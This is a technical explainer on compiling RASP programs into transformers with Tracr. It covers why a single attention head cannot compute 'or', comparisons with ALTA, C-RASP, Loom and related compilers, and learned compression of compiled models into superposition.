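The general rewrite they describe replaces joined selectors with a single selector whose keys hold several values at once. To find the partner of a closing bracket, the original program checks whether each earlier position is an opening bracket and compares its depth, its index and its running number at that depth. If the counts are computed with selector widths, then under the rules for value sets a key that holds all four properties has 4,840 possible values at a maximum length of 10 and 520,200 at a maximum length of 50. Each possible value needs its own dimension in the residual stream. A rewrite tailored to the task might need far fewer dimensions.

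## Why selectors cannot be freely combined with and, or and not

Four of the seven original RASP programs join selectors with "and" or "or", and Tracr accepts almost no such combinations. Joining selectors is simple in RASP, where the "and" of two tables has a 1 wherever both tables have a 1. A compiled model has to produce the joined table with an attention head, which computes a single score for each pair of positions. Lindner and colleagues show that one head can compute "not" and "and" but cannot, in general, compute "or".

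The following selectors illustrate the difference:

```
same   = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
mirror = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
both   = same and mirror
either = same or mirror
```

`same` selects every position that holds the current token. `mirror` uses `opp_index` from the reversing program to select the position equally far from the other end. A palindrome test could use `both`, because every letter of a palindrome matches its mirror image. On the input "abca", the first two positions have these rows:

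| Row | 0: a | 1: b | 2: c | 3: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `same` at position 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `mirror` at position 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `same` at position 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `mirror` at position 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At position 0, `both` should select only position 3, while `either` should select positions 0 and 3. At position 1, `both` should select nothing and `either` should select positions 1 and 2. An ordinary `select` cannot express these conditions directly, because its predicate takes one key and one query. These conditions use two keys (a token and an index) and two queries (a token and an opposite index).

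### "Not" and "and"

A single selector is easy to negate. `not same` is equivalent to `select(tokens, tokens, !=)`, so the compiler can negate the predicate and build an ordinary attention head.

Lindner and colleagues describe another method, which changes the sign of the direct attention matrix, the part of the QK matrix that encodes the predicate. Selected pairs then score 0 and the others −1. When a selector compares tokens, the matrix has no entries for the padding token, so padding scores 0 under both methods. That score means "not selected" if the predicate is negated but "selected" if the sign is changed.

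For "and", the head adds the direct attention matrices of the two selectors. A pair of positions then scores 2 if it satisfies both selectors, 1 if it satisfies one, and 0 if it satisfies neither. In an ordinary head, Tracr gives the BOS token a score of 1/2, so that the head falls back on it only if the selector picks nothing, and multiplies all scores by 100. For "and", the BOS score has to be 3/2:

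| Position read | Score | Score times 100 |
|---|---|---|
| satisfies neither selector | 0 | 0 |
| satisfies one | 1 | 100 |
| BOS token | 3/2 | 150 |
| satisfies both | 2 | 200 |

At position 0 of "abca", position 3 scores 200 and receives almost all the attention. The BOS token receives about e^-50 (2 × 10^-22) times as much. At position 1, no letter scores more than 100, so the attention goes to the BOS token, as it should for an empty row. A head used to compute selector width must also always attend to the BOS token, which requires a BOS score of 2.

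Changing signs before adding gives two more combinations:

| Combination | Direct attention matrix | Selected pairs | Highest other score | BOS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A + B | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| A and not B | A − B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| neither A nor B | −A − B | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

The method also works for longer chains of "and". With three selectors, a pair that satisfies all of them scores 3, and the BOS score is 5/2.

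### How a reader corrected the first version

The first version of the paper claimed that a single head could not compute "and" except in trivial cases. Its proof required the combined score to equal the product of the two separate scores: 1 if both selectors hold and 0 otherwise. An attention score cannot do this, because it adds up contributions from the different keys. For a fixed query, take one key value that satisfies A and one that doesn't, and let them contribute x₁ and x₀. Let y₁ and y₀ be the corresponding contributions for B. The product would require:

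```
x₁ + y₁ = 1        x₁ + y₀ = 0
x₀ + y₀ = 0        x₀ + y₁ = 0
```

The left-hand equations add up to 1 and the right-hand ones to 0, although both sums contain the same four numbers.

The argument is correct about scores, but a head needs the right attention weights, not scores of exactly 0 and 1. The first version had set the softmax aside, on the grounds that rescaling the QK matrix could recover the zeros and ones. Gurkenglas, a user of the online forum LessWrong, objected and suggested adding the two QK matrices and letting the softmax suppress the scores of 1. The original suggestion included a dummy token that always scores 2, so that this works even when no other position does.

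vlad m, who writes in the thread as one of Tracr's developers, agreed that this got around the proof but saw a conflict with default values. If a dummy token always scores 2, a BOS token with a score of 1/2 never receives attention, and Tracr needs it for empty rows. Gurkenglas replied that a BOS score of 1.5 makes the dummy unnecessary. vlad m accepted this and thought that support for "and" would be easy to add, though he had doubts about arbitrary mixtures of "and" and "or".

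In the revised paper, Lindner and colleagues thank Gurkenglas for pointing out the mistake. A new appendix, with results derived by János Kramár, contains the construction for "and" and a proof about "or". They did not add this "and" to the compiler, because its result cannot be combined further in arbitrary ways.

### Why the same sum fails for "or"

If the BOS score goes back to 1/2, the summed matrix gives the correct result for "or" in some cases, but not all. Every pair that satisfies at least one selector scores 1 or 2, which is above the BOS score, and every other pair scores 0. At position 1 of "abca", for example, positions 1 and 2 satisfy one selector each, so both score 1 and each correctly receives half the attention.

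At position 0, the scores are unequal:

| Position read | Satisfies | Score times 100 | Correct weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `same` | 100 | 1/2 | about e^-100 |
| 3 | `same` and `mirror` | 200 | 1/2 | about 1 |

If these positions hold the numbers 10 and 20, an aggregate should return 15, but the head returns 20. A factor smaller than 100 does not help, because the gap between 1 and 2 is the same as the gap between 0 and 1. Any factor small enough to give scores of 1 and 2 similar weights also gives substantial weight to positions that score 0.

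Negating "neither A nor B" does not produce a working selector for "A or B", even though the two are equivalent in ordinary logic. The matrix for "neither" is −A − B, and changing its sign gives A + B, which has already failed. A sign change correctly negates a selector only if its pairs have exactly two different scores, and the matrix for "neither" produces three (0, −1 and −2).

A different QK matrix might seem to offer a way out. It could, for example, include weights between the token in the query and the index in the key. But for any fixed query, the score of a position is still a sum of one part that depends on its token and another that depends on its index. This is enough to rule out `either`. Take four-letter words that start with "a", and consider what position 0 must select:

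1. Position 0 selects itself, because it holds the current token. It also selects position 3, its mirror image, whatever letter is there. The two positions must therefore have equal scores, whether position 3 holds "a" or "b".
2. Replacing "a" with "b" at position 3 must leave the score there unchanged. The index stays the same, so the two letters must contribute the same amount.
3. Replacing "a" with "b" at position 1 then leaves the score there unchanged too. But `either` must select position 1 if it holds "a" and not if it holds "b".

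The last requirement contradicts the others, so no single head that reads only these keys and queries can compute `either`.

### Lemma F.1

Lindner and colleagues prove a general version of this result as Lemma F.1. It concerns two selectors, A and B, and rests on these premises:

1. The query and key of A and the query and key of B occupy four separate, orthogonal subspaces.
2. One head has to compute "A or B", and its QK matrix reads only from these subspaces.
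3. The temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax, goes to 0. Tracr's factor of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 1/100. As the temperature falls, the attention weights must approach equal weights on the selected positions and 0 elsewhere. The BOS score can take any value that makes this work.

The proof also requires that every combination of query and key values be possible. Under these conditions, a head can compute "A or B" only if one of the predicates is constant or both have rank 1. A constant predicate has the same value for every query-key pair. A rank-1 predicate holds exactly when the query meets one condition and the key meets another.

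For example, "the query is a closing bracket and the key is an opening bracket" has rank 1, but equality does not:

| Query | Rank-1 example: key ( | Rank-1 example: key ) | Equality: key ( | Equality: key ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a rank-1 table, all rows that contain a 1 are identical. The two rows for equality each contain a 1, but in different places, so the equality table is not rank 1. The tables for < and <= generally aren't either, since a larger query accepts more keys. When its premises hold, the lemma therefore rules out "or" for most of the comparisons that RASP programs use.

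The proof generalises the argument about four-letter words:

1. Suppose that B is not constant. Then B accepts some pair of query and key values and rejects another.
2. With the accepted pair, "A or B" selects a position whatever its key for A is. Changing A's key must therefore leave the score unchanged, for every query of A.
3. With the rejected pair, changing A's key may affect the score, but the effect must be the same for every query of A. B's query and key may both differ from those in the previous step. But B's key adds the same amount before and after A's key changes, so it cancels out, and the contribution of B's query does not depend on A's query.
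4. With the rejected pair, "A or B" has to select exactly what A selects. All queries of A rank A's keys in the same order, and the selected keys must share the highest score. Any two queries that select something therefore select the same keys, which means that A has rank 1.
5. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that B has rank 1, unless A is constant.

The printed proof leaves out the contribution of B's query at the end of the second step. The omission does not affect the conclusion, because the missing term is the same for every query of A.

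### What the lemma leaves open

Lindner and colleagues leave open whether "or" is possible when both predicates have rank 1. Adding up contributions settles the question under the lemma's other premises. Take a query that meets the query conditions of both predicates, and suppose that each predicate also has a real condition on the key. "Or" then has to give the same score to keys that meet both key conditions, only A's, or only B's:

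```
x₁ + y₁ = x₁ + y₀ = x₀ + y₁
```

This forces y₁ = y₀ and x₁ = x₀. Keys that meet neither condition then get the same score as the rest, so the head wrongly selects them too.

"Or" remains possible if one of the rank-1 predicates ignores the key. Suppose that A depends only on the query. Let a be 1 if the query satisfies A, let b be 1 if it meets B's query condition, and let g be 1 if the key meets B's key condition. This score then works with a BOS score of 1/2:

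```
score = 2a + b − 1 + (1 − a)g
```

| a | b | Score if g = 1 | Score if g = 0 | Selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | all |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | all |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | those with g = 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | none |

No term multiplies two query conditions or two key conditions, so a QK matrix can produce this score.

The lemma also doesn't cover selectors that share an input, or values that can never occur together. Gurkenglas had already noted that a BOS score of 0.5 gives a correct "or" if at most one of the selectors holds for any pair. This selector picks each position and its mirror image:

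```
select(indices, indices, ==) or select(indices, opp_index, ==)
```

Equality does not have rank 1, but the sum of the two matrices works here. The selectors usually pick different positions, which each score 1. In the middle of an odd-length input, they pick the same position, which scores 2. No other position should receive attention there, so the higher score causes no problem. Lindner and colleagues leave a general account of such exceptions to future work.

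### Ways around the restriction

If two selectors have the same keys and the same queries, a single `select` can apply both predicates. "And", "or" and any other combination then work, because the direct attention matrix has a separate entry for each pair of values. One of the inputs can also be a constant, as in an example by Lindner and colleagues, written here with the key as the first argument:

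```
select(tokens, indices, <=) or select(tokens, "a", ==)
select(tokens, indices, key <= query or key == "a")
```

The two lines mean the same thing, but the second needs only one key and one query. Lindner and colleagues implemented boolean combinations only for simple cases like this, where the selectors have the same keys and queries.

For other selectors, the programmer can create the agreement with the general rewrite mentioned earlier, which stores several values in one s-op. For `either`, one new s-op holds the token and index of each position and serves as the key. Another holds the token and `opp_index` and serves as the query:

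```
key_both   = (tokens, indices)
query_both = (tokens, opp_index)
either     = select(key_both, query_both,
                    same token or key's index == query's opp_index)
```

This avoids the lemma because each combination of values has its own dimension, so the head no longer has to add separate contributions. It works for every boolean combination, but the number of dimensions needed is the product of the sizes of the value sets.

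With 10 letters and a maximum length of 10, `key_both` has 100 possible values. `query_both` has 200, because Tracr infers 20 values for `opp_index`. The model therefore needs 300 more dimensions in the residual stream and 300 hidden units to fill them. The direct attention matrix has 200 × 100 = 20,000 entries, whereas the two matrices that "and" adds together have 300 in total and need no new s-ops. An MLP must also compute the combined s-ops before the head can use them, which can make the model deeper.

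A program that needs only the number of selected positions can avoid a joint "or" head. It can count the positions for each selector separately and subtract those that it has counted twice:

```
width(A or B) = width(A) + width(B) − width(A and B)
```

At position 0 of "abca", this gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, the correct count for `either`. The last term needs a head for "and", which Tracr does not provide for selectors with different inputs, but the term is zero if the selectors never pick the same position. Averages are harder to combine because the program would have to multiply each average by its count and divide the total by the combined count.

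Sometimes a program can avoid combining selectors. For example, a sort that first makes its keys distinct needs only one comparison.

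## Other compilers and the programs they accept

Many of Tracr's restrictions come from its design. It has no loops, it gives every possible value of a categorical s-op its own dimension, and it produces a new set of weights for every program. Other researchers have made each of these choices differently. Their systems accept programs that Tracr cannot compile, but usually cannot do something that Tracr can.

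### Source languages

The system most similar to Tracr is ALTA (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), a language with its own compiler. An ALTA program declares variables with their ranges, a set of attention heads, and one Python function that updates the variables at each position. This function can read all the variables at once, whereas a SequenceMap in Tracr takes two inputs. ALTA's function reads numerical variables through buckets, which are intervals that the programmer lists.

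ALTA accepts programs that Tracr rejects for computing a non-linear function of two numbers or averaging numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, an ALTA program can average the tokens 1, 2 and 3 and output the number of the bucket that contains the result. It can't output the average itself, because ALTA's outputs must be categorical.

ALTA is stricter about attention because its `select` doesn't accept a custom predicate. A head selects the positions whose key equals the query or, if the query is a set, belongs to that set. For a position to select all earlier positions, its query must therefore be the set of their indices. A head still compares one key with one query, so `either` from the previous section would need a key that combines token and index.

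B-RASP and C-RASP are smaller languages that theorists use to establish exactly what certain transformers can compute. Their programs are mostly tests that accept or reject a string. Every variable in B-RASP is true or false, and the matching transformers use masked hard attention. Each position attends only to the earlier position with the highest score, or to the latest of these if several tie (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025, *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*). These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, the sets of strings that can be built from finite sets by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. B-RASP has no averages, so it has no counterpart to `frac_prevs`.

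C-RASP counts positions instead of picking one. The following program for balanced parentheses is adapted from Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*:

```
opens    = number of "(" so far
closes   = number of ")" so far
violated = opens < closes
balanced = (number of violated positions so far == 0)
           and (opens == closes)
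```

The program accepts a string if `balanced` is true at the last position. For "())(", the counts of opening and closing parentheses both end at 2, but the program rejects the string because the first three characters contain more closing parentheses than opening ones.

C-RASP programs have no maximum input length. They can also use "and", "or" and "not" freely, because they combine true-or-false values at one position rather than whole selectors. But when a program counts the positions that meet a condition, that condition can depend only on the position being checked, not on the position where the count is computed. C-RASP therefore can't fetch the token at a computed index, which Tracr's reversing program does.

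*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that a C-RASP program of depth k can define a language if and only if a fixed-precision transformer of depth k can recognise it. Fixed precision means that the number of bits per number does not grow with input length. A program's depth is the number of levels of nested counting operations. The program above counts violations that depend on other counts, so it has depth 2, and a transformer with two layers can recognise its language.

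Neither language contains the other:

| Test | B-RASP | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|
| more a's than b's | no | yes |
| the last letter other than e is b | yes | no |
| an even number of a's (parity) | no | no |

The C-RASP column comes from Jiang and colleagues, and the B-RASP column follows from the link to star-free languages.

### Loops, and the parity of a bit string

Parity is a useful test because a short program with a loop can compute it for any length. Tracr has to count the ones first:

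```
ones   = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, key == 1))
parity = ones mod 2
```

On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the head in Attn 1 attends to the BOS token and the two ones and writes 1/3. MLP 1 turns this into the count 2. Attn 2 is empty, and MLP 2 looks up 2 in a table and writes 0, for "even".

Four layers are enough for any maximum length L, but the table needs L + 1 rows, and the model rejects longer inputs. At the default steepness of 100, it should also fail on some inputs within that limit. According to the step formula, when an input has ten ones, MLP 1 writes 0.45 into the dimension for 10 and 0.55 into the dimension for 9, so the parity comes out odd instead of even. A higher steepness would prevent this. These figures come from the formulas rather than from running the model.

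Since C-RASP cannot express parity, the depth equivalence implies that no fixed-precision transformer of the kind it covers can recognise parity at every length, whatever its weights or number of layers. Shaw and colleagues mention an earlier construction by Chiang and Cholak that handles arbitrary lengths, but its numerical precision must grow with the maximum length.

ALTA lets the number of layers grow with the input. Its compiler produces one attention layer and one MLP block, and the model applies them repeatedly. A program can specify when to stop, which makes the result a Universal Transformer, a transformer whose number of layers depends on the input. ALTA's parity program starts with each bit in the variable `parity` and sets `done` to 1 at the first position only. In each pass, two heads fetch both variables from the position to the left, and the MLP applies this rule:

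```
if done == 0 and left_done == 1:
    parity = parity xor left_parity
    done   = 1
```

"Xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. On 1, 0, 0, 1, the variables change as follows:

| Pass | `parity` | `done` |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

The last position ends at 0, and a string of N bits takes N − 1 passes.

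The loop works because ALTA overwrites variables, which Tracr never does. ALTA's MLP cancels the old value as it writes the new one and clears the attention heads' outputs before the next pass. A Tracr user could write out every pass as separate operations, but each pass would need its own layers and dimensions.

In this version the heads find the left neighbour by comparing one-hot indices, so the input still has a maximum length. A second version restricts each head to the position immediately to the left and needs no indices. Its weights work for inputs of any length, but processing 1,000 bits takes 999 passes.

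Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. Even the models that reused their layers failed when a string had more ones than any training string, as would be expected of a model that counts the ones and looks up the answer. The compiled program shows what a looped transformer can represent, but the trained models did not learn it.

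### Storage of values and the size of the model

Like Tracr, ALTA stores categorical variables as one-hot vectors, but its MLPs can be much smaller because they have one hidden unit for every rule rather than one for every combination of values. Each rule includes only the variables it depends on. For example, testing whether five letters form one of 1,000 known words takes 1,000 hidden units with rules, compared with 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, with a full table.

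The largest demonstration is a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The model solves every example in the dataset. Because the program works in many small steps, the longest examples take up to 512 layers.

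*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the storage too, with a modified ALTA compiler that stores a two-valued variable in one dimension instead of two. A rule that detects a 0 then uses a weight of −1.

For C-RASP, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give an upper limit on width of twice the number of program variables, plus a constant. This limit does not depend on the range of the variables. A categorical count from 0 to 100 takes 101 dimensions in Tracr, while a C-RASP count adds two, whatever the length of the input. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' program for balanced parentheses has nine variables, so the limit is 18 plus the constant. They suggest that nearly orthogonal encodings might need less.

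Tracr's extra dimensions let a head compare a count with any other categorical value and fetch information from the matching position. The sorting program uses this operation, which C-RASP lacks.

### Proofs and working code

Tracr and ALTA both come with published compilers. Research on C-RASP consists mainly of proofs, but Jiang and colleagues have written tools for working with C-RASP programs. One checks properties such as whether two programs accept the same strings, and another searches for a program that fits a set of examples. On their benchmarks, the two tools together take at most 300 seconds per task.

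*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a proof, along with code that compiles a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, into a PyTorch transformer for a given length bound. The transformer loops by writing its intermediate steps as output tokens and reading them back. The test run skipped 70–80% of its 10,000 random pairs of machines and inputs because the machine did not halt or its output contained blanks.

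*The Transformer Cookbook* is a manual for people who write weights by hand. It collects recipes for arithmetic in MLPs and for moving data with attention, but it is not a compiler.

### Loom: a computer in eight layers

A looped transformer can also treat the program as data. Giannou and colleagues showed in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) that a ten-layer transformer with fixed, hand-derived weights can carry out one SUBLEQ instruction each time it runs. SUBLEQ subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a given instruction if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this instruction alone is enough for any computation.

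*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) reduces this to eight layers and adds 21 other instructions. Its compiler translates a program written in a subset of C into instructions and places them beside the data in a state matrix. The weights are the same for every program. In the default configuration, the matrix has 155 rows and 1,024 columns, of which 32 are for temporary results, 64 for memory and 928 for instructions. Loom stores numbers and addresses in binary, with −1 for the digit 0 and +1 for the digit 1. A column's address therefore takes 10 rows, where a one-hot vector would take 1,024.

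Each run of the model carries out one instruction:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | fetch the current instruction |
| 2 | read its operands and prepare them for subtraction |
| 3 | follow pointers and search the memory |
| 4 | subtract |
| 5 | write the result to memory |
| 6 | decide whether to jump, and compute the next address |
| 7 | select the address of the next instruction |
| 8 | round the stored digits back to −1 or +1 |

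The head in layer 1 multiplies the digits of the wanted address by those of each column's address and adds up the products. The right column scores 10, and a column whose address differs in one digit scores 8. Loom multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, so the right column gets about 500 million times as much weight as a column that differs in one digit. The column that holds the wanted address also scores 10 against itself, which halves the strength of the fetched instruction. The MLP then restores the digits to full size.

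All 22 instructions share the subtraction in layer 4. Layer 2 prepares the operands so that subtracting them gives the right result; subtracting 0, for instance, copies a number. To find the result's digit with place value P, layer 4 takes the lowest digits of both numbers, up to and including that place, and computes their difference D. The digit is 1 if D lies between −P and −1 or is at least P. For 5 − 3, or 101 − 011 in binary, this gives:

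| P | Lowest digits | D | Result digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 01 and 11 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 and 011 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 |

The result is 010, or 2. Each boundary in the rule is a step made of two ReLU units, as in Tracr's numerical MLPs. A steepness of 1 is enough because D is always a whole number. Turkcan proved the formula correct and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

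The default model has 4.7 million parameters. It runs a Snake game of 210 instructions and a raycasting game of 531. A Sudoku solver has 284 instructions and fits in a smaller configuration with 512 columns. Without an instruction for writing to a computed address, the solver would need 1,085 instructions.

Loom can therefore run programs with loops, which Tracr cannot express, and it needs no lookup table for arithmetic. Its programs are limited by the size of the memory and the number of instruction slots. If a memory search finds two equal values, the head returns a mixture of their addresses. This error is much like Tracr's categorical averages, and the compiler does not check for it. Loom is less suitable than Tracr for testing interpretability tools, because a tool that examines only the weights finds the same interpreter whatever program the model is running.

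Turkcan compares Loom with a 7-layer transformer by Tzamos that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level code format for web browsers. Turkcan says that the transformer receives the program as input tokens and that the record of its execution grows with every step, whereas Loom's state has a fixed size. Percepta, the transformer's developer, instead describes its published code as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights".

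### Compiling into a pretrained language model

Tracr, ALTA and Loom all produce models that can only run programs. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) instead writes arithmetic circuits into existing language models without training. Sah adds dimensions to the residual stream for the circuits, 1,140 in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and 2,555 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

These models use RMSNorm, a form of layer normalization that rescales all the entries at a position by a factor λ, which varies with the input. Tracr avoids this problem by leaving normalization out. Sah stores a reference number r beside each value x. RMSNorm turns them into λr and λx, but their ratio is still x/r. The MLPs recover this ratio with an identity for SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

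```
SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s))

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−e^u r) (−e^u x) du = x/r
```

The integral runs over all values of u. Multiplying both r and x by λ shifts the curve sideways without changing the area under it. The MLP approximates the area with a sum, using hidden units for evenly spaced values of u.

On 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers, Sah reports 99.17% accuracy for Granite and 100% for Qwen. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, gave 42.2% and 61.7%, respectively. These measurements come from a preprint by one independent researcher. The method accepts far fewer programs than Tracr. It handles addition, subtraction and multiplication within fixed size limits, and small logical circuits. It can compute the parity of five bits, but because it has no loops, it cannot do so for inputs of any length.

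Other projects from 2026 also write computations into model weights. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles a small trained network instead of a program. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) uses no source language or compiler, and AI agents write the weights directly.

### Programs that come out of training

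In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) work in the opposite direction from Tracr. According to *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of compilers and language models, they train a modified transformer that can be automatically converted into a readable Python program. Users don't have to write the algorithm first, so they don't have to rework programs that a compiler rejects.

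The restrictions apply to the architecture instead, so training can produce only programs that the modified transformer can express, and the resulting program may fail outside the training data. The researcher also learns the algorithm only after training, whereas a Tracr user knows it from the start. The automatic conversion depends on constraints that ordinary transformers lack, so it does not solve the harder problem of recovering a program from arbitrary weights.

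## Learning a smaller embedding for a compiled model

A compiled model spreads a small computation over a wide residual stream, because Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every s-op in every layer. Trained networks, by contrast, seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which they can do by giving the features directions that are not perpendicular to each other. Researchers call this superposition, and a freshly compiled model has none. Superposition makes trained networks hard to interpret, because each dimension carries traces of several features.

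Lindner and colleagues tried to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions. A smaller model would be more efficient and more like a trained one, and it would let them watch superposition arise in a network whose features they already knew. Earlier studies of superposition had used networks with at most two layers and very simple algorithms, whereas a compiled model carries out several steps and has a label for every dimension.

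### One matrix between the stream and the layers

The method adds one matrix, W, with D rows and d columns. D is the original width of the residual stream and d is the smaller width. Each row of W is the direction in the small stream that represents one of the original dimensions. The model multiplies by W whenever a layer writes to the stream, and by the transpose Wᵀ whenever a layer reads from it. If z is the compressed stream, an MLP layer works like this:

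```
input  = z Wᵀ                   (d numbers become D)
output = ReLU(input W₁) W₂
new z  = z + output W           (D numbers become d)
```

The embeddings, the attention layers and the unembedding use the same W. Tracr's compiled weights stay frozen, so training changes only the D × d entries of W. For `frac_prevs`, which is compressed from 14 dimensions to six, W has 84 entries.

In this form, each layer still receives and returns D numbers, but W can be merged into the frozen weights. WᵀW₁ and W₂W are then ordinary MLP matrices for a stream of width d, and the QK matrix becomes WᵀW_QK W. The merged model is a standard transformer with a narrower stream, and it computes exactly the same function as the unmerged form.

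Lindner and colleagues chose a single shared matrix for simplicity. They mention looser versions, such as using a different matrix for each layer, using separate matrices for reading and writing, or training the layers' weights too. These would allow more realistic compressions, but would also make it easier for training to produce a model that no longer implements the original program.

### The two loss terms

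Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the inputs x:

```
L_out   = loss(f(x), f_W(x))
L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − h_W,ᵢ(x))²
```

Here f(x) is the compiled model's output and hᵢ(x) is the output of its layer i. The terms with a W are the corresponding outputs of the compressed model. L_out is the mean squared error for numerical programs and the cross-entropy for categorical ones. The cross-entropy is large when the compressed model gives the correct token a low probability.

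L_out alone would allow any computation that produces the right answers. L_layer penalises intermediate results that differ from the compiled model's. In `frac_prevs`, for example, it pushes MLP 1 to keep writing a 1 to `is_x` at every "x". Because L_layer is only a penalty, training can still leave a mismatch in one layer if that lowers the total loss. Lindner and colleagues weighted both terms equally and found similar results with other weightings.

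They trained W using AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a weight decay of 0.1. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, with 256 inputs per step. The learning rate fell linearly from 0.001 to 0.000001 over the first half of the run. A run took one to four hours on two CPU cores, depending on model size.

With four letters and a maximum length of 5, `frac_prevs` has only 1,364 possible inputs, but a training run processes 76.8 million. The experiment therefore measures how well W can reproduce a known function, and provides little evidence of how a compressed model would handle inputs it wasn't trained on.

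### Reading the matrix of dot products

If the small stream holds a compressed copy of the original vector x, then z = xW and the next layer reads xWWᵀ. The D by D matrix WWᵀ therefore shows what compression does to each feature. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j:

| Entry of WWᵀ | Effect on what a layer reads |
|---|---|
| 1 on the diagonal | the feature arrives at full strength |
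| 0 on the diagonal | the feature is gone |
| 0 off the diagonal | the two features do not interfere |
| another number off the diagonal | part of one feature shows up in the other's dimension |

Storing all D features perfectly would require WWᵀ to be the identity matrix, which is impossible in a smaller stream because WWᵀ has rank at most d.

Lindner and colleagues write the product as WᵀW. For a matrix W with D rows and d columns, WᵀW is d by d and has no row for each feature, so their heatmap must show WWᵀ. The mix-up probably comes from the published code, which stores W with d rows and D columns, the shape for which WᵀW is correct.

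A small example shows when features can share dimensions. Take three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Feature 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Feature 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, a layer reads 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU removes the two negative numbers and leaves the correct values. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the layer reads 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and after the ReLU both features have half their correct value. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely active at the same time. The dimensions of a one-hot vector are a good example, since exactly one of them is active.

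Lindner and colleagues' compression applies no ReLU when a layer reads the residual stream. In an attention layer, the unwanted numbers directly enter the attention scores, so training has to find an embedding in which they cause little error.

### Fourteen dimensions reduced to six

The compressed `frac_prevs` model performs essentially as well as the original down to about six dimensions, and gets worse below that. Lindner and colleagues examined the version with eight dimensions more closely:

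| Features | What W does with them |
|---|---|
| `tokens:x`, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | gives them mostly separate dimensions |
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | discards them |
| `indices` | gives them overlapping directions |

Discarding the three letters doesn't change the output, because the MLP that computes `is_x` multiplies them by zero. If the 14 dimensions are those counted earlier, the padding dimension is unused too. That leaves ten that the model uses: `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos`, `one`, five positions, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Ten features cannot all have perpendicular directions in eight dimensions, let alone six. The five positions are natural candidates for sharing directions, since no token is in two positions at once. Lindner and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier findings on superposition in toy models.

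The directions for `tokens:x` and `is_x` also overlap, which goes beyond those findings because these two features are not sparse relative to each other. After MLP 1 runs, they are always active together, since `is_x` marks exactly the positions where the token is "x". Lindner and colleagues attribute the overlap to this shared information.

The formulas show why such an overlap need not cause an error. Suppose the two directions have a dot product of 0.2. At an "x", the token contributes 0.2 to what the attention head reads as `is_x`. If the direction for `is_x` is slightly shorter than unit length, so that its dot product with itself is 0.8, the 1 that MLP 1 writes contributes the other 0.8, and the head reads exactly 1. At any other letter, both contributions are zero. These numbers are illustrative, since Lindner and colleagues do not report the individual dot products in their text.

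For comparison, Lindner and colleagues also compressed the model to eight dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not the program uses them. If the four letters are equally likely, the unused dimension `tokens:a` has a variance of about 0.19, while the output `frac_prevs` has an average variance of about 0.09 over five positions, so ranking by variance alone puts the unused dimension ahead of the output. They found that the learned matrix, unlike PCA, keeps the features that the task needs and drops the unimportant ones.

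### Correct sorting with a different encoding

The second test used the program that sorts distinct numbers. The compressed model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its intermediate results did not match the compiled model's. Lindner and colleagues compared the outputs of each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity stayed around 0.8.

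They traced the difference to `target_pos`, the variable that holds each token's place in the sorted sequence. The compiled model represents it as a one-hot vector. The compressed model uses a single dimension, which suggests that it stores the position as a number. Training changed the encoding even though L_layer penalised the change and every weight outside W was frozen.

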